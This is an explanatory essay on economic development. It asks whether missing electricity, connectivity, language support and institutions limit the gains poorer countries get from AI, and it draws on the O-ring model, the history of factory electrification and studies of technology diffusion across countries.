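# Electricity, connectivity, language and institutions as limits on who gains from AI

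## How missing inputs can limit the gains from a new technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as chatbots now reach most countries within days of their release. The same chatbot is available in Norway and Niger, but people in the two countries may gain very different amounts from it. People in Niger could gain less because the country lacks steady electricity, affordable internet, software that works in local languages, and firms and public offices able to act on the results. However, they could gain more because the chatbot supplies a kind of expertise that is much scarcer in Niger than in Norway. Which effect is larger will help decide whether AI narrows the income gaps between countries (convergence) or widens them (divergence).

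AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, described three properties of such technologies: many industries use them as an input, they keep improving, and each improvement makes it more profitable for those industries to develop their own inventions. Those inventions in turn make the technology more worth improving. Their historical examples were steam engines and electric motors, and their modern one was semiconductors. They noted that electric motors cut the cost of power and also let manufacturers redesign the factory.

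A complement is anything that makes a technology more valuable, as reliable power does for a computer. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) models an economy in which a new general-purpose technology first prompts investment in complements, during which output grows slowly or even falls. Growth picks up only when enough complements exist. The model describes a single economy, but it suggests why one country might benefit from a technology much later than another that received it at the same time.

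Comparisons between countries usually rely on the World Bank's four income groups, which sort economies by gross national income per person. Under the thresholds in force until June 2026, the World Bank classed an economy as low-income if its 2024 figure was $1,135 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,495, upper-middle-income up to $13,935, and high-income above that. Niger is in the lowest group and Norway in the highest. The labels are coarse, and revised statistics can change them. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7 per cent, which raised its measured income per person.

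### From access to gain

Saying that AI has "reached" a country can mean four things. Access means a person could use the tool if she wanted to, because she has a device, a charged battery, a signal and money for data. Use means she does use it. Productive use means she applies it to something that matters for her work, studies or health, well enough to change what she does next. Gain means the change leaves somebody better off, in income or welfare.

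A shopkeeper in Niamey who wants to know how much rice to stock before a holiday may have a phone too old to run a chatbot. She may have the chatbot but use it only for entertainment. She may get sound advice but lack the credit to buy the rice. Or she may buy the rice and sell it all by drawing customers from the shop next door, which raises her income but hardly changes the neighbourhood's. Some large gains never show up as income, such as when a mother learns in time that her child's fever is dangerous.

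Adoption figures are a poor guide to how people use a technology. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the gap in AI adoption between richer and poorer countries was shrinking, but cautioned that the data do not show how intensively people use AI or whether they use it for work or leisure. Access is also limited in low-income countries, where less than half of the population has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access.

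### When inputs multiply

A model from development economics shows why several mediocre inputs can do so much damage together. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. He considered a product that requires n tasks and gave each worker a quality q: the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, once that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe a cook who ruins one dish in twenty, or a cook whose every dish is worth 5 per cent less than it might be. Expected output is then

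y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α is a number between 0 and 1 that governs how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everybody performs perfectly.

Kremer was writing about workers' skill. The arithmetic carries over to a clinic or a firm that needs four things before an AI tool pays off, say electricity, an internet connection, trained staff, and managers who act on the results. Write output as A × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄, where A is the level of technology, AI included. If each input has a quality of 0.95, output is 0.81A. If each has a quality of 0.7, output is 0.24A. Every input in the poorer country is about a quarter worse, and output is about 70 per cent lower. (The qualities are illustrative, not measurements.)

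If better AI raises A by 10 per cent in both countries, starting from A = 1, output rises by 0.081 in the richer country and 0.024 in the poorer one. Both outputs grow by 10 per cent, so the richer country still produces 3.4 times as much, but the absolute gap widens from 0.57 to 0.63. This is divergence if measured by the absolute gap, but not by the ratio, which economists usually use to compare incomes.

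Capital makes the starting gap bigger. Firms in Kremer's model use more capital where mistakes are less likely to waste it. If capital can move freely between the two countries and α is one third, output varies with the product of the four qualities raised to the power 1.5, and the ratio rises from 3.4 to 6.2. A 10 per cent rise in A lifts output by about 15 per cent in both countries and again leaves the ratio unchanged.

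A technology that adds a task does change the ratio. Kremer found that more skilled workers will use more complex technologies, since every added task is another chance to fail. Suppose an AI system would raise A by 40 per cent but also requires digital records, and that each country's records are as good as its other inputs, 0.95 in the richer country and 0.7 in the poorer one. The richer country multiplies its output by 1.4 × 0.95, or 1.33. The poorer one multiplies its output by 1.4 × 0.7, or 0.98, so low adoption there is a sensible decision rather than a failure to see the technology's benefits.

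The model probably overstates how much poor infrastructure reduces output. It treats failures as independent, but a single power cut can stop the lights, the router and the computer together, and should count as one failure. It also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, as when two mediocre chefs cannot match one good one. A firm with a bad grid connection, however, can buy a diesel generator, though at extra cost.

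### When the scarcest input decides

Under a stricter rule, the scarcest input alone sets output. A clinic with electricity at 0.3, a connection at 0.6, staff at 0.7 and an AI tool at 0.8 would have an output of 0.3. Improving the tool to 0.95 would leave output at 0.3, while improving the electricity to 0.5 would raise it to 0.5. Electricity is the binding constraint, the shortage that currently limits output, until it passes 0.6 and the connection becomes the scarcest input.

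The World Bank uses a case from Thailand to illustrate what it calls moving bottlenecks. Clinics tried a Google Health tool that checks photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes. Once the tool was in place, lighting became the limit. The system rejected more than 20 per cent of the nurses' images because the rooms did not match the conditions in its training data. The internet was also slow, so uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics, which slowed the queue of patients.

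Jones (2008), in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, applied the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link to whole economies. Jones also argued that weakness spreads because firms buy from one another. These purchases of intermediate goods equal about half of revenue, so a 1 per cent loss of productivity in every firm reduces the economy's output by about 2 per cent: the original 1, then a half through more expensive supplies, then a quarter through the suppliers' own supplies, and so on. An unreliable grid would therefore hurt even a firm with its own generator, by raising its suppliers' prices.

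### When AI supplies the scarce input

AI could substitute for a scarce input as well as work alongside it. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026), the economist Daniel Björkegren cites figures of two doctors for every 10,000 people in Kenya and 37 in the United States. If an AI system could do the work of two doctors per 10,000 people in each country, it would double the supply in Kenya and add about 5 per cent in the United States. The patients it treated in Kenya would probably also be sicker on average, because more serious cases go untreated where doctors are scarce.

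The case for AI does not depend on replacing doctors outright, which no current system does. The World Bank breaks occupations down into tasks and describes several ways AI can make a small supply of experts go further. It can take over the hardest tasks in a job, so that people with less training qualify for it. It can let people in a related occupation take on a task, as when a junior agricultural adviser identifies a pest that once required a trained agronomist. It can also speed up tasks that workers already do. These options are appealing partly because training a physician takes almost a decade. However, they come from economic theory, and the World Bank acknowledges that causal evidence on each is still developing.

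In the four-input example, if AI raises the quality of trained staff to 0.95 in both countries and nothing else changes, the richer country gains nothing because its staff were already at that level.

| How inputs combine | What AI does | Output, richer country | Output, poorer country | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | Raises A by 10 per cent | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 3.4, unchanged |
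| They multiply | Lifts staff to 0.95 | 0.81, unchanged | 0.24 to 0.33 | 2.5, down from 3.4 |
| The scarcest sets output | Lifts staff to 0.95 | 0.95, unchanged | 0.70, unchanged | 1.4, unchanged |

If the inputs are multiplied together, the poorer country gains 36 per cent and catches up somewhat, though three inputs at 0.7 still keep it far below the richer one. If the scarcest input sets the limit, it gains nothing, because electricity, connection and management are all still at 0.7. The World Bank cites weak links as a reason for optimism, arguing that a technology tends to achieve most where the resource it augments is scarcest. That argument works if expertise is the weak link, but the same reasoning supports pessimism if the weak link is electricity.

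In the World Bank's framework, the value of AI for development depends on three factors: capabilities, concentration and complements. Capabilities are the tasks AI can perform, especially the non-routine thinking that poorer countries have too few trained people to do. Concentration is the control of the leading models, chips and data centres by a small number of companies in a few countries. It creates dependence but spares everyone else the cost of building such systems. Some complements, such as electricity, connectivity and capable organisations, are necessary wherever people deploy AI, while others, such as local data and local technical skill, fit a model to a particular place. The World Bank therefore advises most countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local conditions, and only a few to try to advance the frontier.

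The sharpest disagreement is over whether a shortage of skilled workers lowers or raises the gains from AI. Björkegren points out that low- and middle-income countries employ fewer than 10 per cent of their workers in skilled knowledge work, compared with 41 per cent in high-income countries. Current tools need a good deal of human guidance, so firms in rich countries add them to the jobs of managers and professionals they already employ. Countries with few such workers have less opportunity to do this. If AI could do whole jobs unaided, the same shortage could make the gains large, since a small manufacturer could ask for a complete marketing strategy without employing anyone who could write one. Even then, the gains could be modest in some industries. Björkegren doubts that millions of data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, which face other constraints.

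### Telling the two hypotheses apart

The substitute hypothesis is that AI helps most where expertise is scarcest, while the complement hypothesis is that it helps most where supporting inputs are already in place. Both could be true, since a rural clinic with good power and no doctor might gain more than any other kind. But such clinics are unusual. Places short of doctors tend to be short of power and bandwidth too, and for them the two hypotheses make opposite predictions.

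A correlation between electricity access and AI use would not prove that a lack of electricity limits AI use, because income affects both. Rich countries can more easily afford power stations and software subscriptions. Low wages can also explain why a technology goes unused. The World Bank observes that Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam seldom use automated sewing equipment that has existed for decades, and that the reason is rarely a missing input. Labour there is cheaper than the machines. Some AI tools will go unused in poor countries for the same reason, and better infrastructure would not change that.

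A better test is to relieve one shortage, leave the others as they are, and see whether the gains from AI rise. An ideal experiment would give some clinics reliable power, some an AI tool, some both and some neither. The group with power alone is essential because electricity is useful even without AI. Suppose power alone let a clinic treat five more patients a day, the tool alone two more, and both together twelve more. The combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains by five patients, which would indicate complementarity. To test the substitute hypothesis, researchers would instead compare the effects of the same tool in clinics with equally good power and connections but different numbers of doctors.

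Positive results of this kind are easier to interpret than null results. If the tool helps clinics with new power lines no more than it helps clinics without them, electricity may not matter much for AI, or a slow internet connection may still be limiting the gains.

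## American factories and electric power, 1880 to 1930

The electrification of American factories comes close to such a test, because cheap power reached some towns decades before others. It is also the standard example of a technology whose gains came only once complements were in place. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that the gains came only after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around electricity, and that most had good reasons to wait.

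### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. The engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts linked these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. By estimates made at the time, turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Longer shafts meant more friction, so owners had reason to pack machines close to the engine, often on several floors. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

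The first electric factories replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Under this system, called group drive, a manager could run one department at night and leave the rest of the factory switched off. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. However, fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of those costs.

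The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafting. A machine used power only when it was working. Manufacturers could spread machines over a single floor in the order materials passed through them, instead of moving half-finished goods back and forth. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter, with skylights and overhead cranes. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing space. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. In 1901 an engineering professor reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines and workers, though such reports came mainly from enthusiasts.

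Unit drive also cost more to install. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. Toolmakers had to redesign their products too. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range, and a textbook of 1928 still described built-in motors as only a trend.

### The surge of the 1920s

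Devine's figures show how far electricity had spread before productivity took off.

| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 per cent | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 per cent | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 per cent | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 per cent | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent in the following decade. Output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital together. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that in manufacturing it grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Its growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups,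 which suggests a cause that most of manufacturing shared.

By 1919 motors already supplied more than half of factory power, but these figures show little benefit by then. One reason is that the electric share counts a motor turning an old line shaft the same as one built into a lathe. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used. Devine infers that unit drive became common only after the First World War, from debates among engineers, the slow redesign of machines and the late growth of electric utilities. David and Wright add that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, and that this correlation strengthened during the 1920s. It is therefore plausible that reorganisation caused the surge, but the evidence is based more on timing and correlation than on direct measurement.

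Other conditions helped electricity raise productivity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently, and an investment boom gave them the chance to build new plants. Studies that divide growth among its sources, including David's, credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth also sped up in Britain and Japan as their factories electrified, so purely American causes cannot be the whole explanation.

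### Central power stations and cheaper electricity

Early on, a manufacturer who wanted electricity usually had to generate it. Factories' own generators supplied 64 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. Alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances, and the steam turbine made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones.

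David and Wright say factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. Prices fell partly because state regulators largely replaced town governments in overseeing utilities, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks. Cheap purchased power mattered most to small manufacturers, many of whom had rented both floor space in large buildings and power from the landlord's shaft.

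Some utilities also supplied expertise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation work for free. Its sales engineers promoted higher productivity as part of the service, since a factory could easily install motors and gain little from them.

Even when electric power was cheap, scrapping a steam-powered plant that still worked was rarely profitable. David and Wright consider this the main reason factories were slow to adopt electricity before the 1920s. Many owners added motors to their existing equipment and so got only part of the benefit.

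### Was the obstacle reorganisation or the price of power?

National figures cannot separate these explanations, because power became cheaper at about the same time as manufacturers built new factories. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses local differences instead, following 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Within each area, it compares industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little. It then tests whether the gap between them grew faster in areas within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper. This method removes the effect of any local advantage, such as a good river port, that helped all industries equally.

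By 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant had already raised labour productivity in industries that needed a lot of power by about 4 per cent relative to industries that needed little. The effect reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and then levelled off. There was no such difference in 1880, before factories had electricity. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally and ignored location, they found no clear gain until 1930, much as David had. They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, and that the need to reorganise mattered less.

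These results still allow for reorganisation to have been important. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries used more capital per worker, employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and had a wider range of occupations. Firms apparently reorganised quickly once cheap power made it worthwhile. The data do not record whether a factory used shafts or individual motors, so the growth of the effect between 1900 and 1920 could reflect better layouts, wider adoption or both. The effect in 1900 is also surprisingly large, given that electricity then drove under 5 per cent of factory machinery nationally, although the share near the dams was presumably higher.

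Records from individual factories give more support to David. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Mills that electrified raised their total factor productivity by about 9 per cent relative to mills that did not. They installed more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the gain, and they neither ran more night shifts nor made noticeably better products. The records do not describe layouts, so Damron infers by elimination that these mills must have arranged their machines better.

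Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1 per cent more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits David's account, though better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify completely.

Damron also found obstacles outside the factory. In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to use it, mostly because they had more capital. Of the 136 cotton mills that opened after 1919, all but 19 used electricity. Five of the 19 were in towns with no electrified mill, and three had moved into existing factories.

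A rough calculation suggests that installing motors accounted for only part of electrification's effect on productivity. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If that meant a quarter of manufacturing electrified and gained 9 per cent, as the cotton mills did, manufacturing productivity would have risen by about 2 per cent. The studies that attribute at least a quarter of the decade's growth to electrification imply a contribution of more than 10 per cent. Those estimates may be too high, or other industries may have gained more than cotton. But much of the difference could also have come from factories that already had motors and reorganised in the 1920s, and from new factories designed for electricity.

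The two accounts are consistent if the main constraint changed over time. In most places, manufacturers first lacked cheap power, and without it they had no reason to redesign their factories. Once they had it, their old buildings and equipment became the main constraint.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay before a new technology raises productivity may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and redesigned work. These are investments, because they pay off over several years, but official statistics mostly leave them out.

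Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its operations. Statisticians record 100 workers and 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though the ten workers have produced something of value. A year later all 100 are back in production and make 112 units, so measured productivity is 12 per cent above where it started. Statisticians treat the whole increase as a gain in efficiency, although part of it is the return on an investment they never counted. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

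The same point follows from the formula that economists use to calculate productivity growth:

gA = gY − sK × gK − sN × gN

Here gY, gK and gN are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, sK and sN are the shares of income going to capital and labour, and gA is the remainder, the growth of total factor productivity. In the early years, gY is too low because it omits the new procedures firms are creating. Later, gK is too low because it omits the growing stock of procedures already in use. The error disappears once the creation of new procedures and the stock of existing ones both grow at a steady rate.

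Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of replacing its recorded assets, the difference may reflect training and procedures that came with those assets. Using this method, the researchers estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official measure, with software the most important source of the error. The effect of AI was small but growing, though the estimate predates ChatGPT. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, since a bubble in technology shares would look like hidden investment.

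David held that the gains from electricity arrived late, while the J-curve implies that some gains come earlier than the statistics show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite electrification as a precedent but did not estimate the size of the J-curve effect for it. The effect may have been fairly modest, because much of the spending went on motors and buildings, which statisticians count as capital.

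### What carries over to AI

Firms probably need to reorganise work to gain from AI, as factories did to gain from electric power. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same jobs, forms and approvals is much like a mill that used a motor to turn its old shafts. An insurer's AI system might assess a claim in a minute, but the customer will still wait a week if three managers have to sign the decision in turn. Redesigning that process takes managers' time and enough money to get through a period of lower output. Both are harder to find in poor countries, where firms tend to have less access to credit.

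Unlike electrification, adopting AI does not require a firm to replace its buildings and machinery. A small firm can subscribe to an AI service for a month and cancel if it proves useless, whereas a mill owner had to commit capital for years. The part of the delay that came from waiting for old plants to wear out should therefore be much shorter for AI. A factory also needed large amounts of cheap electricity on site, while someone using a chatbot needs only enough reliable electricity for a phone or laptop and a connection to a distant data centre.

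Having less old equipment can even be an advantage. In 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. Damron sees this as a sign that newer industrial regions can leapfrog older ones. But North Carolina's mills also had the complements, since from 1905 the Southern Power Company invested in southern cotton mills to win them as customers.

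## How 25 technologies reached poor countries after 1800

The American record covers one technology in one country, but the economist Diego Comin and several colleagues have compared many technologies across most of the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimated how intensively each country used a technology once it had arrived. It found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown.

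### Splitting a diffusion curve into two numbers

The 25 technologies run from the mule spindle for spinning cotton (1779) to the internet (1983). They include steamships, telephones, electricity, tractors, heart surgery and personal computers. The records measure some technologies by output, such as tonnes of steel from electric furnaces, and others by the number of machines.

A diffusion curve plots a country's use of a technology over time, here relative to national income and on a logarithmic scale. It usually climbs steeply and then grows more slowly. The curves for one technology have much the same shape in every country, but their positions differ. A curve sits further to the right if the technology arrived later, a delay called the adoption lag, which Comin and Mestieri count in years from invention. It sits lower if the country uses less of the technology even after many years. This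 level is the intensity of use, which they compare with the average of 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan.

Apart from a term for economy-wide conditions, their equation is

y = Y + h + bt + c × [0.3 × ln(t − v − D) − 0.7 × w]

Here y, Y and w are the logarithms of the country's use of the technology, its national income and its income per person. The year is t, the year of invention is v and the adoption lag is D, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The logarithm of that number rises quickly at first and slowly later, which makes the curve bend. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently, so the researchers can estimate D from the bend. The height h differs between countries and gives the intensity, while b and c are the same for all of them.

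If a country's records begin after the curve has straightened, nobody can tell from them when the technology arrived. Largely for this reason, Comin and Mestieri could use only 65 per cent of their 1,841 country-technology pairs.

Comin and Mestieri express intensity in terms of productivity rather than as a simple count of machines. An intensity of 47 per cent, the average in their sample, lowers output as much as if the technology were only 47 per cent as productive as in the West. Intensity could be low because few firms use the technology, an interest group has obstructed it, or a complement is missing, such as roads for lorries.

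### Earlier arrival and wider gaps in use

The average adoption lag was 130 years for spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Lags fell in Western countries and fell faster in non-Western ones. The table gives values calculated from Comin and Mestieri's trend lines.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity elsewhere (West = 100) |
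|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55 |
| 1880 | 23 years | 42 years | 19 years | 41 |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years | 26 |

The decline in intensity is less regular than the table suggests. The trend accounts for only 11 per cent of the variation outside the West, and the largest gaps are not in the newest technologies. Across all countries with usable data, average intensity was 83 per cent of the Western level for spindles and 75 per cent for steam and motor ships. It was only 27 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for harvesters, but 55 per cent for personal computers and 47 per cent for the internet. These averages cover different sets of countries, so the comparison is rough. Still, much of the fall seems to have come with technologies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so extending the trend line to AI would be unwise.

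### Fifty years late, or a third as much

Suppose a technology takes 30 years to spread through the leading country, while its annual benefit there rises steadily from zero to 100 and then stays at that level. One poor country gets the technology 50 years late but then uses it just as fully. Another gets it 5 years late but never uses it at more than a third of the leader's rate.

| Years after the leader starts | Leader | 50 years late, full use | 5 years late, one-third use |
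|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 0 | 17 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| 60 | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 |

The early country is better off for the first 60 years, and its total benefit stays ahead until about year 88. Most people alive when the technology appeared would sensibly prefer to live there. But only the late country eventually closes the gap completely. Anyone comparing the two in year 10 would see the technology only in the early country, and could easily misjudge which would catch up.

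### How much of the income gap this explains

Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To find out how much of this divergence technology could explain, Comin and Mestieri put their trends for lags and intensity into a model of economic growth. If lags and intensities stay constant for long enough, the model gives

income ratio = e^(g × L) × (1/I)^(1/0.7)

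where g is the leader's growth rate, L is the number of extra years the poorer country waits, and I is its intensity relative to the leader's. The exponent 1/0.7 magnifies differences in intensity, because a more productive economy can also afford more of the equipment and materials that go into production.

Long delays in adopting technology led to large income gaps only once technology began to improve quickly. Before the Industrial Revolution, incomes in Western Europe grew by about 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate, a country that adopted each technology 42 years before another would end up only about 9 per cent richer. At the modern rate of 2 per cent, the same lead would eventually make it 2.3 times as rich.

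In the simulation, the best available technology starts improving faster in 1765. Western growth picks up around 1830 and growth elsewhere around 1870. Differences in adoption lags produce about half of the divergence up to 1900. Shorter lags during the twentieth century would by themselves have returned the income ratio almost to its 1820 level by 2000, but a widening gap in intensity of use more than offset their effect.

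The same formula shows what would happen if every technology followed one of the two patterns in the example. With 2 per cent growth, the leader would be 2.7 times as rich as a country that got everything 50 years late but used it fully, and 5.3 times as rich as a country that got everything 5 years late but had an intensity of one third.

The simulated income ratio grows 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, against 3.9-fold in the historical data. Comin and Mestieri describe this as about 75 per cent of the divergence, down from 80 per cent in their 2013 working paper. They get 75 per cent by dividing 2.95 by 3.9, but by that method a model with no divergence at all would still account for 26 per cent (1 divided by 3.9). Using logarithms avoids this problem and gives about 80 per cent, which happens to match the 2013 figure.

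### Eighty, forty and twenty years

The World Bank uses a simpler comparison to show that technologies now spread faster. It reports that high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely, and that this lag fell to about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet.

These figures probably measure the time between a technology's invention and its widespread use, not the gap between rich and poor countries. The World Bank cites Comin and Mestieri, who count lags from invention, and Indermit Gill's Brookings essay *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (2020), which gives the same three numbers for the time from invention to widespread use.

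The difference matters because a technology can take decades to become useful anywhere. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find an average adoption lag of 37 years. Yet their estimates for individual countries are all between about 33 and 40 years, so the slowest country was only about seven years behind the fastest.

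Comin and Mestieri's trends imply that countries outside the West waited about 19 years longer than Western ones for a technology invented in 1880, and 4 years longer for one invented in 1970. The World Bank's figures of 40 and 20 years are much higher, perhaps partly because wide adoption comes later than first arrival. In all the sources, the wait has shortened. Gill expected AI to take about 10 years to go from invention to widespread use, and ChatGPT had users in many poorer countries within months.

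None of this shows how much people use a technology after it arrives, and the World Bank cautions that gaps in how intensively people use technologies remain large. Fast arrival removes one cause of divergence, but in Comin and Mestieri's simulation another cause mattered more in the twentieth century.

### Have the newest technologies broken the pattern?

Fink and colleagues added six technologies to the original 25: electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). They confirmed that, among technologies invented before 1990, intensity outside the advanced economies was lower for newer ones, but the gap narrowed for technologies invented later. They estimated that intensity in the average country was 98 per cent of the advanced-economy level for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G.

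The three mobile networks are the study's only technologies from after 1990, and their data count people who live within range of a signal. A farmer with 4G coverage but no phone counts as much as someone who streams films all day. Coverage is also capped at 100 per cent of the population, but the method compares it with national income, so a poor country with good coverage can easily outscore a rich one. For the internet and mobile phones themselves, Fink and colleagues put average intensity at only about 44 per cent. Their results are good evidence that networks have spread but only weakly support the claim that use has converged.

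*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) gives a better reason to think that light use need not last. It found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrinks by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve it in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with a growing gap in intensity, because late adopters can catch up for decades and still level off below the leaders. However, Comin and Mestieri estimate a single intensity for each technology in each country, so their method would miss a country that began with light use and later learned to do more.

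### Is low use a cause of low income or a result?

The simulation estimates how technology affects income, but income also affects technology use, because poorer people buy fewer cars and computers. Comin and Mestieri's main estimates allow for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to national income. If demand rises faster, poor countries will seem to use technologies lightly because they are poor. The histories of the United States, Britain and France suggest that it does rise faster, with a 1 per cent increase in income raising demand by roughly 1.6 to 2 per cent. When the researchers allowed for this faster rise, intensity of use still diverged, and by their way of counting the model still explained 67 per cent of the divergence in income.

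The last term of the diffusion equation, 0.7 × w, creates a harder problem. Low wages should make a technology cheaper to run, so the equation predicts that poor countries will use more of it relative to their income. If a country has a tenth of the leader's income per person and a tenth as many computers per person, long after computers reached both, the two countries use computers equally relative to income. But because the equation predicted heavier use in the poor country, it assigns that country an intensity of 0.1 to the power 0.7, or 20 per cent. With an intensity of 20 per cent, the income formula makes the leader ten times as rich, which is the income gap assumed at the start.

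Part of the match between simulated and actual incomes may therefore come from the equations rather than the records of technology. Comin and Mestieri argue, however, that nothing in their estimation forces simulated incomes to match actual ones. The computer example ignores their adjustment for economy-wide conditions, but they report that removing it hardly changed their estimates. The 75 per cent is best read as a sign that the histories of technology and incomes are consistent, not as the share of divergence that low use caused.

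Electrification gives more direct evidence that using a technology can raise income. Near American hydroelectric plants, industries that needed a lot of power did better than others, which local income would not easily explain.

Low use and low income may also share causes. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries rank in much the same order across technologies. In *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006), they calculated how many years earlier the United States had reached other countries' level of use for each of ten technologies. A country far behind in one technology tended to be far behind in the others, and in income. A country's use of earlier technologies therefore helps predict its use of the next one. If each technology faced its own obstacles, such as land too hilly for tractors, the rankings should vary more. Poor schooling, scarce credit or weak government could hold back many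 technologies at once, but so could low income itself.

The reason the gap in intensity grew is less clear. Comin and Mestieri point out that geography has hardly changed in 200 years and that the quality of institutions has converged, so neither is an obvious explanation. Newer technologies also do not consistently need more capital than older ones. The researchers do not report testing whether newer technologies need more complements. If newer technologies do, Kremer's model implies that the gap could widen even while institutions improved.

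Early data on AI fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. The World Bank reports that in 2025 consumers used chatbots more intensively in countries with better electricity and internet access, higher literacy, more years of schooling and more effective governments. This held after researchers accounted for income per person, so income is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But these advantages tend to occur together, so comparing countries cannot easily separate their effects.

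## Measured AI use by country in 2025 and 2026

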